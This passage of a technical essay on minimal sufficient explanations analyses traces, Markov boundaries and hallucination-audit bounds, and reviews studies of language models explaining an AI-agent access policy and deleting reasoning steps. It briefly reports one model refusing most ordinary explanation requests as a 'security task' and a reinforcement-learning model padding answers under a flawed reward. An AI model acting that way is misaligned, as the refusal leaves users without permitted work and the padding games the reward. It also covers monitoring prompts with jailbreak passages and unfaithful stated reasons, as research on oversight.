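Other ways of reporting the family also have trouble here. Each of the nine features that the classifier does not use belongs to 70 minimal sets, while the tenth, the only one it uses, belongs to one. The Holler–Packel index counts these memberships, so it ranks the tenth feature last. The Deegan–Packel index also ranks it last, giving it 1/127 and each of the others 14/127. Reporting a single set works better, but only by chance. The deletion algorithm returns the tenth feature if at least five of the others come before it in the order of removal, which happens in half of all orders.

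Constraints on the possible inputs can also reduce the number of minimal sets. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) describes a company that shortlists computer science graduates based on which of four courses they took. For a student who took all four, the decision has two minimal sets if we ignore the university's rules: {logic, knowledge representation} and {knowledge representation, probability}. The university requires every student to take logic or probability. It also requires probability for artificial intelligence, and artificial intelligence or logic for knowledge representation. Among the combinations these rules allow, knowledge representation is enough alone, and it is the only minimal set.

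Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never force an explanation to become longer, because every minimal support set computed without the constraints contains one computed with them. Their method leaves the classifier undefined on cases the constraints rule out, so those cases can't count against an explanation. Counting these impossible cases as "no" would give the longest explanations for a "yes".

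### Keeping the explanations that cover the most cases

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is the comparison of coverage described earlier, which discards an explanation if another covers all the same feasible cases and more. The example with ten features has 512 feasible cases. The explanation that names the tenth feature covers 256 of them, and each explanation with five features covers 16 of those 256. The remedy therefore discards 126 of the 127 explanations and keeps the right one. It also keeps {a} rather than {b}, and {woman} rather than {pregnant}.

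Two explanations can also cover exactly the same cases. Cooper and Amgoud define a preferred version that keeps one representative from each group of equivalent explanations. In the warehouse example with a shared stock record, {P, W} and {P, V} cover the same parcels, so this version keeps only one of them, but it keeps both when the records are separate because the two sets then cover different parcels.

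The remedy doesn't always find the premises that the model uses, however. Suppose the shop's records also include a flag, R, that is true whenever at least one warehouse has the item, and the model ignores it. {P, R} covers every paid parcel with stock anywhere, which is more than {P, W} or {P, V} covers, so the remedy would keep only {P, R}. That set describes well which parcels ship, but the model never uses R. Gorji and Rubin decided not to require the widest coverage for a different reason, which is that doing so can eliminate shorter explanations.

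The remedy also takes much more computation. A single feasible case that matches an ordinary explanation but gets a different answer is enough to refute it. Confirming that an explanation has the widest coverage requires showing that every rival with wider coverage fails, and each rival may need its own counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this check is Π₂ᴾ-complete, which probably makes it harder than any problem in NP or co-NP. Finding an explanation that passes takes at most one such check per feature.

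They also offer a faster version that checks explanations only against a sample of cases. For m cases and n features, it takes time proportional to at most m²n², and it works even for a model that nobody can inspect. But a sample can make features look dependent on each other when they aren't. In one of their examples, the rule is "a and b, or c and d" and the sample has six cases. None of the six has a true and b false, so a alone appears to guarantee a "yes" that depends on both a and b. They point out that using a sample is mathematically the same as imposing a constraint that allows only the sampled cases.

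Explanations based on a sample of cases can also contradict each other. A program might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations apply to a platypus. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this cannot happen when the explanations hold over all feasible cases.

### Several Markov boundaries

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose variables to predict an outcome. A Markov blanket of an outcome is a set of variables whose values, once known, make all the other variables uninformative about the outcome. A Markov boundary is a minimal Markov blanket. If the outcome is a model's answer, the premises always determine it, and every feasible assignment has a positive probability, then the Markov blankets are exactly the global support sets.

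The uniqueness theorem also has a statistical version. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) shows that, under an assumption about the probability distribution, the overlap of two Markov blankets is also a Markov blanket. The underlying condition is the intersection property. Distributions with this property always have a single Markov boundary, according to *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* by Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013). *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) states that a strictly positive density, which rules out no combination of values, is enough to guarantee a unique boundary. Statnikov and colleagues say that distributions with several boundaries are common in practice, and they provide a family of algorithms, TIE*, that finds all the boundaries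 of a distribution.

Several Markov boundaries arise when different variables or groups of variables carry the same information about the outcome. In an example from *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020), variable A carries the same information as C, and B carries the same information as D and E together. The outcome has four Markov boundaries, and F is the only variable in all of them: {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}.

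Wang and Wang (2017), in *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, prove that every case of this kind requires an impossible combination of values. If a variable belongs to some Markov boundaries but not all, then it has a value that never occurs with some possible combination of the other variables. Their proof changes one group of variables and then another, much like the construction of w above. In one of their examples, X and Z can replace each other without being exact copies, and X is never 2 when Z is 0.

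They also prove that the boundary is unique exactly when the variables shared by all the boundaries form a boundary on their own. The same holds for support sets, local or global. There is only one minimal set exactly when the indispensable premises alone fix the answer. So once the leave-one-out tests have identified those premises, checking whether they fix the answer shows whether there are several minimal sets. For the paid parcel, the tests give {P}, and {P} doesn't guarantee the "yes", so there must be more than one minimal set.

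Wang and Wang's main result concerns scores. They ask for a measure of how strongly one variable influences an outcome, and they set four requirements:

- We can calculate it from the joint distribution of the variables and the outcome.
- It is zero for a variable outside a unique Markov boundary.
- It is positive for a variable inside a unique Markov boundary, and at least as large as the information that the variable adds to the others there.
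- It changes continuously as the distribution changes.

They prove that no measure can meet all four requirements for a variable that belongs to some boundaries but not all. Suppose two variables are exact copies. If we add a little random noise to one, the other becomes slightly more informative, and the only boundary contains the clean variable and excludes the noisy one. If we add the noise to the other variable instead, the two swap places. Both noisy distributions can be as close as we like to the original, so continuity would require each variable's score to be both positive and zero. So when premises duplicate each other, a score based only on how premises and answers vary together must fail at least one of these requirements.

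Real data can contain a lot of this duplication. In *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults*, Kraus, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for Markov boundaries of survival among 1,015 variables, including 828 small RNA molecules, in 707 people aged 71 or over. They found 115 equivalent boundaries for five-year survival, each with 13 to 15 variables, and 10 for ten-year survival. Some of these boundaries may look equivalent only because the sample is too small, relative to the number of variables, to tell them apart.

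For two-year survival, four of the RNA molecules and a measure of everyday physical function appeared in every boundary. Kraus and colleagues expect the variables shared by all the boundaries to be direct causes of survival, provided that no unmeasured factor influences both those variables and survival. They expect any remaining direct causes to be among the variables that appear in only some boundaries, mixed with false positives.

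## What is lost by keeping only the shared premises

The trace is the set of premises that all of an answer's minimal support sets share. It determines the answer if and only if the answer has just one minimal support set. Wang and Wang proved the corresponding result for Markov boundaries, and the proof for support sets takes two steps.

- Suppose there is only one minimal support set, M. The intersection of a single set is the set itself, so the trace is M, which fixes the answer.
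- Now suppose that the trace T fixes the answer, and let M be any minimal support set. T lies inside M, because it contains only premises that every minimal set has. No proper subset of M is a support set, so T must be the whole of M. This is true of every minimal support set, so there is only one.

The argument uses only the meaning of "minimal". It therefore covers local and global support, and even the probabilistic versions that aren't monotone.

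When an answer has several minimal support sets, each contains at least one premise that the trace leaves out. Darwiche and Hirth's terminology reflects this. Every decision has exactly one set of necessary characteristics, which may be empty, but they call it the "necessary reason" only when it is also the decision's only sufficient reason.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a classifier answers "yes" when at least two of its first three features are true and ignores a fourth. If all four are true, the minimal sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which have no member in common, so the trace is empty. The trace is also empty for a rule that answers "yes" to everything, because the empty set then fixes the answer. An empty trace can therefore mean that the answer depends on nothing, or that every premise it depends on has a substitute.

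### A hallucination that the definition misses

Abdaljalil and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination when its trace contains an unsupported premise. The parcel with a shared stock record is enough to show that this test can miss an unsupported assumption. Neither this counterexample nor the next one, about the risk bound, comes from their paper. Both are derived here from its definitions, under these assumptions:

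- The list contains three premises: P (the customer has paid), W (warehouse W has the item) and V (warehouse V has the item).
- W and V copy a single record, so they have the same value in every feasible assignment. P can be true or false whatever the record shows.
- The question states that the customer has paid and doesn't mention stock, so P has support and W and V have none.
- The model follows the rule P ∧ (W ∨ V), takes the item to be in stock and answers "yes".

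Each stock premise determines the other, so the minimal global sets are again {P, W} and {P, V}, and the trace is {P}. P has support, so the answer doesn't count as a hallucination under the definition. But the "yes" also depends on an assumption about stock that the question doesn't support, and the answer would be "no" if the record showed no stock.

A language model could easily produce such a list by stating one assumption in two wordings, such as "the item is in stock" and "the item is available to send".

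Corollary 1, the result that a perfect audit prevents hallucinations, applies to an ideal reasoner who uses only the premises that passed. The example doesn't contradict it, because this model uses the stock premises anyway. But a test for hallucination is most useful when a model may not have followed its instructions. The failure also affects how the paper classifies errors. Lemma 1 divides the total risk into "assumption error", the loss on hallucinated answers, and "inference error", the loss on all others. If the item has run out, the wrong "yes" counts as an inference error, even though the inference was sound and the assumption was false.

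For this rule, the two copies have to match in every feasible case. Suppose a paid parcel can have stock at W and none at V. It differs only in W from a paid parcel with no stock anywhere, and the two get different answers, so W enters the trace and the case counts as a hallucination under the definition. The uniqueness theorem of Bassan and colleagues implies that a counterexample in the global form always requires some impossible combinations, but one in the local form does not. If the warehouses keep separate records and both have stock, the trace for the paid parcel is still {P}, and the test again fails to detect the unsupported stock premises.

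A simple repair is to count an answer as a hallucination when the supported premises together fail to fix it. In the example, {P} doesn't fix the "yes", so the repaired test catches the error. It also catches everything the original test does, because no support set can omit a premise in the trace. Corollary 1 still holds, since the ideal reasoner's answer depends only on premises that passed the audit. The repaired test needs just one support check.

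### A risk bound that can be too low

Theorem 3, the paper's bound on the harm from a fallible audit, charges for a wrongly rejected premise only if that premise is in the trace of the best answer. The trouble is that a premise with a copy is never in the trace. Keep the shared stock record, and assume the following:

- Every question states that the customer has paid and that the item is in stock. All three premises therefore have support, and the right answer is always "yes".
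- The audit never rejects P. It wrongly rejects W with probability 0.1 and V with probability 0.1, independently.
- The reasoner answers "yes" if at least one stock premise passes. If neither does, it presumes that the item is out of stock and answers "no". (Abdaljalil and colleagues explicitly allow conservative presumptions about unvalidated premises.)
- A wrong answer has a loss of 1.

| Stock premises that pass | Probability | Answer | Loss |
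|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | Yes | 0 |
| Only one | 0.18 | Yes | 0 |
| Neither | 0.01 | No | 1 |

With a perfect audit the reasoner would never be wrong, so the fallible audit adds 0.01 to the risk. The bound's first sum is zero because no premise is unsupported. The second sum is also zero, because the audit never rejects P, and W and V are not in the trace. The bound is therefore zero, although the audit causes one wrong answer in a hundred. The added risk depends on the reasoner's presumption. A reasoner that presumed the item was in stock would be right by luck. If the reasoner instead declined to answer, at a loss of 0.3, the audit would add 0.003 to the risk.

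Abdaljalil and colleagues would be right that the bound is always safe if the loss from withholding two premises together never exceeded the sum of the losses from withholding each alone. When the two premises are copies, withholding either one alone causes no loss, but withholding both causes a loss of 1. Counting W and V as used wouldn't help, because each one's term in the sum would still be zero.

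The gap can become large. Suppose an order has 20 items, each with two copied stock premises, and the rejection rates stay the same. The audit loses both premises for at least one item with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, but the bound is still zero.

The assumption that errors are independent is also optimistic. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a method that audits scientific claims condition by condition and treats the audit outcomes as approximately independent. But it notes that outcomes become positively correlated when several conditions depend on the same evidence sentence. The same correlation seems likely for two copies of one fact. If the audit always rejects both copies or neither, it loses both for a single parcel 10 percent of the time.

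Audits that are too lenient cause the same problem in the first sum. Suppose the question doesn't mention stock, the item has run out, and the audit wrongly passes each of the two copies independently with probability 0.2. At least one copy passes 36 percent of the time, and the reasoner then wrongly answers "yes". Neither copy is in the trace, so the bound is again zero.

Counting groups of premises repairs the bound for overstrict audits. The minimal change sets of the paid parcel are {P} and {W, V}. If the audit passes at least one member of every minimal change set, the premises that pass still fix the answer. The added risk is therefore at most the sum, over all minimal change sets, of the chance that the audit rejects every member. This sum is 0.01 for the parcel, which is exact, and 0.2 for the 20-item order, slightly above the true 0.18. The bound assumes that every listed premise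 has support and that the premises determine the right answer.

### An access policy with every minimal set listed

These counterexamples are artificial, and they don't show how often an answer has several minimal sets. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, studied a case in which a program can list every minimal set. They wrote an access policy, GlassGate, that allows or blocks an AI agent's requests to use tools such as email and payments. A request has ten features, including the tool, the target domain, the caller's role and the kinds of data involved, and there are 124,416 possible requests. Eight rules each block a particular combination of feature values, and the policy allows everything else.

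For 52 percent of requests, the decision has more than one minimal local support set. This happens because the rules can produce the same decision in different ways. Copied or derived features are not the cause, since every combination of values is possible. By the theorem, the trace does not determine the decision for any of these requests.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to email credentials to a public website. This breaks only one rule, and the only minimal set consists of the tool, the target domain and the presence of credentials. The trace is the same set, so an audit log that recorded only the trace would still contain the full reason for blocking the email. The result is different for a request that breaks two rules. Suppose an intern without elevated authorization asks to transfer a payment, the declared intent is bulk export, and the request contains financial data.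 One rule blocks payment transfers without elevated authorization, and another blocks bulk exports of financial data by interns. Either rule is enough to block the request, and the two have no feature in common, so the trace is empty and the log would contain no reason for the block.

Arunkumar and colleagues included a simple baseline, single-flip, which changes one feature at a time and cites every feature whose change flips the decision. This is the leave-one-out test, so single-flip should return the trace if it tries every alternative value. It used 28 trial requests per case, which is consistent with trying them all. The tool has twelve values, which gives 11 possible changes, and the three yes-or-no data features give 3 more. The paper doesn't list how many values the other features have, but if the target domain and the declared intent have four each and the remaining four features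 have three each, they add 14 changes, for a total of 28. These sizes also reproduce the 124,416 possible requests and the 54.6 percent that the policy blocks.

In a test on 64 requests, single-flip found an exact minimal set for 33 (51.6 percent). Its traces fixed the decision in the same 51.6 percent. The theorem predicts this match, because a single-flip trace that fixes the decision must be the only minimal set, and is therefore exact.

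Single-flip has a precision of 0.75 in the study, where precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set. Every feature in a trace belongs to every minimal set, so any trace that isn't empty should score 1. The study scores empty traces as zero, so an average of 0.75 over 64 requests means that 16 traces were empty. That leaves 15 requests for which the trace contained some features but not enough.

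| Result of single-flip | Requests |
|---|---|
| Fixed the decision | 33 |
| Named some features but didn't fix the decision | 15 |
| Named nothing | 16 |

Across all 64, single-flip included an average of 1.08 fewer features than the smallest minimal set. The 33 exact answers had no shortfall, so the other 31 were short by about 2.2 features on average. For comparison, the smallest minimal sets in the study's larger sample of 120 requests averaged about three features.

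GlassGate is a single policy, and its rules overlap by design. Arunkumar and colleagues also balanced their test cases by decision and by the size of the minimal sets, so the 64 requests aren't a random sample. The 52 percent figure therefore doesn't generalize to the premises behind language models' answers. It does show that an ordinary-looking set of eight rules can produce several minimal sets more than half the time.

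### Language models looking for a minimal set

The study mainly tested whether language models can explain such decisions. It gave a model one request and the decision, but not the rules. The model had 30 turns, and in each it could try an altered request or check whether a given set of features fixed the decision. Its answer counted as exact if it matched any of the minimal sets, so the scoring treated one minimal set as a sufficient explanation.

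Arunkumar and colleagues then added an instruction to remove any feature that the decision didn't need, which is the deletion algorithm put into words. The table gives the share of exact answers on 120 requests.

| Model | Tools alone | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 51% |

Flash-Lite usually made the opposite mistake from single-flip. Without the instruction, its sets fixed the decision 94 percent of the time but had about two more features than necessary. Sonnet's scores mostly reflect formatting. On 55 of the 120 requests it wrote prose instead of the required format and scored zero, but when it committed to an answer, it was exact more than 90 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 was exact on all 21 requests it answered, but those were easier than average, and it declined the rest because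 it treated them as a security task. The study ran all these models with their thinking mode off, so they might do better with it on.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, found no exact set in 64 requests, even with the instruction. After training on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm, it found exact sets 92 percent of the time. It did much worse on three public access policies it had never seen, where its sets still fixed the decision 94 percent of the time but only 48 percent were minimal. Haiku, which had no such training, found an exact set for all 47 of its requests under those policies when given the instruction.

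The small model seems to have learned a routine that suited GlassGate. It made ten checks, one for each GlassGate feature, even for a policy with only three features. Similarly, a copy trained on five public policies was exact in 92 percent of cases on those policies but 28 percent on GlassGate.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their first reward gave more weight to fixing the decision than to leaving out unnecessary features. The model began adding unnecessary features, and its share of exact answers fell from 58 to 33 percent on the requests used to track training. With a corrected reward, the share rose only from 53 to 56 percent on the 64 test requests, and a second run with the same reward fell to 6 percent.

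### The case for the trace

The trace can leave out premises that matter, but every premise in it is indispensable, because every support set contains the whole trace. For example, Single-flip often returned too few features, but the precision figure implies that it never included one from outside the minimal sets. The trace is a good place to start for someone who has time to verify only a few premises.

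However, the premises in a trace are indispensable only in a narrow sense. Each is indispensable while the others keep their values, but the answer may stay the same when several change at once. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that answers "yes" when Z is true and X and Y have the same value. If all three are true, the only minimal set is {X, Y, Z}, and changing any one of them changes the answer, but changing X and Y together leaves it at "yes".

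The trace also takes little computation to find, even for some complex models. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) shows how to find indispensable features efficiently in any classifier with two classes and two-valued features, including neural networks. The trace doesn't depend on the order in which a program tests the premises, unlike the result of the deletion algorithm.

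Most of the harm comes from presenting the trace as a complete explanation, and checking whether the trace alone determines the answer can prevent this. If it doesn't, the answer has several minimal sets. A log can record that fact, and the deletion algorithm can find one of the sets without retesting any premise in the trace. In the GlassGate test, this check would have shown that the trace was a complete explanation for 33 requests and incomplete for the other 31.

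*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) combines the same two kinds of test for written reasoning. It treats the effect of removing one step as that step's "unique marginal support", and it also tests whether groups of steps preserve the answer, because there may be more than one smallest sufficient group.

Looking at many cases can also recover what a single trace omits. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the classification of at least one input, and they score each feature by counting such inputs. Among the 16 possible parcels with separate stock records, payment scores 12, each warehouse scores 4 and gift wrap scores 0. Both warehouses are missing from the trace of the fully stocked parcel but appear in the traces of other parcels. If the two stock premises always match, though, no feasible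 case can reveal them in this way.

### What merging duplicates leaves unsolved

Asking for a list without redundant entries removes some of these failures. If W and V copy the same record and the model merges them, the trace contains both payment and stock. If nothing supports the stock premise, the definition now records a hallucination.

Merging the two copies of the stock premise also repairs the risk bound, but it increases the risk tenfold. The audit rejects the single premise with probability 0.1, and the reasoner then answers wrongly, so the added risk is 0.1, which matches the bound. With two copies, the added risk was only 0.01 because the reasoner answered wrongly only when the audit rejected both.

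Premises can be redundant without being duplicates. For example, a shop gives a discount on orders of more than ten items that cost over $100 in total. A model lists the number of items, the price of each item and the total cost. Any two of these determine the third, so the answer has three minimal global sets with two members each, and the trace is empty. No two entries are duplicates, so none can be merged. Deleting one entry would leave the other two as the only minimal set, but the trace would then depend on which entry someone chose to delete, and the intersection was meant to avoid that kind of arbitrary choice.

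Alternative routes are even harder to remove. Separate records for two warehouses are different facts, although a list could replace them with the premise that some warehouse has the item. A list for the two-out-of-three rule could similarly include the premise that at least two of the features are true. If premises keep being merged this way, the only one left is that the conditions for a "yes" are met, and the trace is complete but doesn't explain the answer.

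GlassGate has no duplicates, yet more than half of its requests have several minimal sets. The global form of the definition would avoid this problem because GlassGate has only one minimal global set, but that set contains all ten features, since each decides the outcome of at least one request. A log based on it would list the same ten features as the reason for every decision.

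## Testing the definitions on language models

A program can list every minimal support set of an access policy, because the rules give each request one definite answer. A language model's answer probabilities, however, shift slightly after almost any change to its input. Its premises are also pieces of text, and researchers usually delete them rather than change their values. Both facts affect what counts as a support set and how much we can trust a leave-one-out test.

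### Answers that are nearly the same

Requiring exactly equal probabilities would put nearly every premise in the trace, so anyone who wants to measure support has to allow some tolerance, ε. A set S then supports the answer within ε when

Whenever two feasible assignments y and z agree on every premise in S, each answer's probability differs by at most ε between them.

The version with a tolerance is still monotone, so one leave-one-out test per premise finds the trace. But there can now be several minimal global sets, even when every combination of values is possible. The answer probabilities for the mixed assignment in the earlier uniqueness proof can differ by ε from those for y and by ε from those for z. So the premises that two support sets share are guaranteed to support the answer only within 2ε.

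Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.80, plus 0.04 if the customer wants gift wrap and 0.04 if the customer has ordered before. With a tolerance of 0.05, holding either premise fixed is enough, because the other can move the probability by only 0.04, whereas both together can move it by 0.08. Each premise alone is therefore a minimal set. The two sets have no member in common, so the trace is empty.

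The problem is worse when many premises each have a small influence. If each of 100 premises adds 0.01 to the probability of "yes", that probability ranges from 0 with none of them to 1 with all of them. At the same tolerance, any 95 of the premises form a minimal support set. There are more than 75 million such sets, and the trace is again empty.

Some experiments use a coarser standard. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) sample five answers from a shortened piece of reasoning and require at least four to be correct. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 70 percent of the time passes this test 53 percent of the time, so a search that tries many deletions will accept some by luck.

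### Deleting a premise instead of changing it

Deleting the sentence "The customer has paid" is different from stating that the customer hasn't paid, because the model may still answer as if the customer had paid. If it does, its answer stays "yes" when the sentence is deleted but becomes "no" when the sentence is changed to "The customer has not paid". Payment is then indispensable under the original definition, but a deletion test doesn't detect this.

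In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test on two Claude models. A model's decision changed 61.5 percent of the time on average when they gave a contrasting value to the factor it had named as most important, and 53.1 percent of the time when they blanked that factor out.

For deletion, a natural definition is that a set of premises supports the answer if the model gives the same answer from that set alone as from the full input. Testing a set takes one run if the model is deterministic. But this kind of support isn't monotone, because adding text can change the answer. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which the user said they liked one of the options. They collected questions on which this hint switched a model's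 answer to the option the user liked, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B.

A failure of monotonicity also affects the leave-one-out test. Suppose the item is in stock, the model says "yes" only if it reads that the customer has paid, and the prompt contains three sentences:

- P: The customer has paid.
- K: The couriers are on strike today.
- E: The strike has ended.

| Sentences shown | Can the parcel ship? |
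|---|---|
| P, K, E | Yes |
| K, E | No |
| P, E | Yes |
| P, K | No |
| P | Yes |

The only minimal support set is {P}, so the trace is {P}. But deleting E also changes the answer, because nothing else indicates that the strike is over. A leave-one-out test would report both P and E.

Only half of the earlier theorem is sure to hold for language models. Deleting an indispensable premise always changes the answer, and the proof of this requires only that the list of premises be finite. But a premise whose deletion changes the answer may not be indispensable.

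Leave-one-out results give an upper limit on the size of the trace if the trace is defined by deletion, with the same premises and the same standard for "the same answer". The limit does not apply to a trace defined by changing values, and random variation between runs can make it less precise.

### Minimal cores of written reasoning

Chowdhury and Manocha, in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, applied deletion to written reasoning, treating each step as a premise. They define a minimal core as a smallest set of steps that preserves the answer. In rough set theory, "core" instead means the intersection of the minimal sets, which can be much smaller. They tested GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on six collections of questions covering mathematics, science and common sense.

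Their search is a version of the deletion algorithm in which the order of deletions is decided along the way. Each round tests deleting each remaining step on its own. Among the deletions that preserve the answer, the search makes the one that seems to do the least harm, measured for example by the drop in confidence in the answer. A solution with T steps takes at most on the order of T² tests. Because monotonicity can fail, the search may stop at a set that isn't minimal.

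On average, the search removed 46 percent of the steps, shortening solutions from 9.9 steps to 5.3. The shortened solutions led to the original answer in 86 percent of cases. The results varied with the difficulty of the questions. The search removed 61 percent of the steps from GPT-5's solutions to the school-level problems in GSM8K, and the shortened solutions led to the original answer in 96 percent of cases. For the smallest model on AIME24, a set of competition problems, it removed 34 percent of the steps, and the original answer was kept in 77 percent of cases.

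The 86 percent figure should be 100 percent, because the search accepts a deletion only if the answer survives, and the paper proves that the final set preserves the answer. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but randomness is one possible cause. If a model's answers vary between runs, the search will accept some deletions by luck, and a later run on the same steps may give a different answer. Whatever the cause, 46 percent probably overstates how much this search can delete while reliably keeping the answer, though a better search might delete more.

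When a model read a core taken from a different model's reasoning, it gave the original answer 85 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the complete reasoning and 64 percent for randomly chosen steps of the same total length. The cores evidently contain information that other models can use, although some of that information may be the answer itself.

One of the paper's examples gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². The core consists of three steps that expand (a + b)², substitute the known values and arrive at 58. The search deleted two other steps, which solve for the numbers, 3 and 7, and check that 9 + 49 = 58. Those two steps are another way to reach the same answer, so the minimal sets probably have no step in common. It is also unclear why the search kept all three steps in the core, since the last one already states the answer.

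### What counts as one step

The result also depends on where one premise ends and the next begins. The two copies of the stock premise, for example, entered the trace only once they were merged. More generally, under monotone support, a merged premise is indispensable exactly when its parts together form a change set. Splitting a premise can also take it out of the trace, even though neither merging nor splitting changes the model.

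Chowdhury and Manocha varied the units and the tolerance. Their stricter criteria limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

| Criterion and unit | Share of steps deleted | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, numbered steps | 46% | 88% |
| Divergence at most 0.10 | 39% | 91% |
| Divergence at most 0.05 | 34% | 93% |
| Same answer, sentences | 51% | 86% |
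| Same answer, paragraphs | 33% | 90% |

Between a third and a half of the reasoning could be removed, depending on the setting. The stricter criteria also preserved more answers, which fits the idea that some of the original deletions succeeded by luck.

### Removing one step at a time

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran the leave-one-out test on written reasoning. They gave four reasoning models 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 harder ones from MATH-500, with three attempts at each problem. They studied only the 1,880 correct solutions out of 2,520. In a sample of these, they deleted one step at a time and counted how often the answer became wrong.

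| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 steps (0%) | 62 of 743 (8.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 (3%) | 3 of 2,604 (0.1%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 11 of 248 (4.4%) | 7 of 1,416 (0.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 (8.9%) | 8 of 3,744 (0.2%) |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the models themselves or an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the answers in this test. If the judge gave them, the table describes what a reader of the reasoning needs, which may differ from what the model needs.

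Since these rates are upper limits, the trace by deletion contains at most 8.9 percent of the steps in any of the eight settings. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, it is empty for every solution tested. Qwen3's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems average about 62 steps, so its 3,744 steps probably come from around 60 solutions. Only 8 of those steps changed the answer, so at least about 50 of the solutions have an empty trace. A report of only the shared steps would therefore be empty for most of these answers.

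A second test helps explain the low rates. Zhai and colleagues kept only the beginning of each solution and forced the model to answer at once. They could cut 61 to 93 percent of the steps from the end, and in six of the eight settings the first step alone was enough for at least half of the solutions. When they kept only the last 5 percent of the steps for QwQ-32B on MATH-500, the judge accepted these as enough every time. If the first step and the last few steps are each enough, the answer has two support sets with no step in common, so no step can be indispensable.

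However, the first step often restates the problem, and these models might solve some problems without any written steps. The measure can't identify those cases because it always keeps at least one step.

### Two studies that disagree

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and found that how often the answer changed varied far more than in the other study. On GSM8K, a deletion changed the answer 4.8 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 87.5 percent for o4-mini, and more than 90 percent for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They attribute the high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B also had such training, and their answers rarely changed in the other study.

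The two studies used different models and divided the text differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Some of the high rates also look suspicious. When o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, its answer changed after 88 percent of deletions. Given only one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer just 1.6 percent of the time, though guessing would match about half the time. Either the model almost always switched to the opposite answer or, more plausibly, many of its responses contained no usable answer and were counted as changes. High rates like these shouldn't be treated as evidence of long chains of indispensable steps until unusable answers have been ruled out as the cause.

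The Kimi-K2.5 results are the most useful for judging the intersection. The model solved 96 percent of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2 percent when asked for the answer directly. Three stricter versions of the direct prompt produced no correct answers, so the answer format probably didn't cause the low score. But deleting a single sentence from the reasoning changed the answer only 1.4 percent of the time, and one sentence alone reproduced the answer 91 percent of the time. The answers clearly depended on the reasoning, although almost no individual sentence was indispensable.

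Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern scaffolding. They call the reasoning decorative when it barely improves accuracy and deleting its steps rarely changes the answer. They also argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest rates of changed answers. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, they say, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so the answer should change at most 1/k of the time. They conclude that GPT-5.4, which had a rate of 0.1 percent on the film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

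This reverses their own inequality. If the rate is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.1 percent would imply at most 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to explain that rate, because with two full warehouses, deleting either one never changes the answer. GPT-5.4's low rate is therefore compatible with both redundant and decorative reasoning. Comparing accuracy with and without the reasoning is a better way to tell them apart.

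### The factors that models cite

Written reasoning contains many steps that nobody would offer as an explanation. Pawar and colleagues asked a more direct question, which was whether the factors that a model names as most influential really affect its decision. They tested eight models or settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks with 100 invented cases each:

- Advisor recommendation: the model reads 18 facts about a client and chooses one of 13 financial advisors.
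- Prompt monitoring: the model rates the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice.

After each decision, the model named its top three factors from a fixed list. The researchers then gave each factor two scores, each based on three runs. The necessity score is the share of runs in which the decision changed after they altered that factor alone. They altered client factors by substituting a contrasting value and prompt factors by deleting the passage. The sufficiency score is the share of runs in which the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and blanked out or removed the others.

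| Average over the eight models | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left out, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left out, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations are on a scale from −1 to 1, so these values mean that the stated order contains some information but is far from reliable. The bottom two rows give the share of responses in which a factor the model did not name scored higher than the weakest of the three it named. In prompt monitoring, the models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more.

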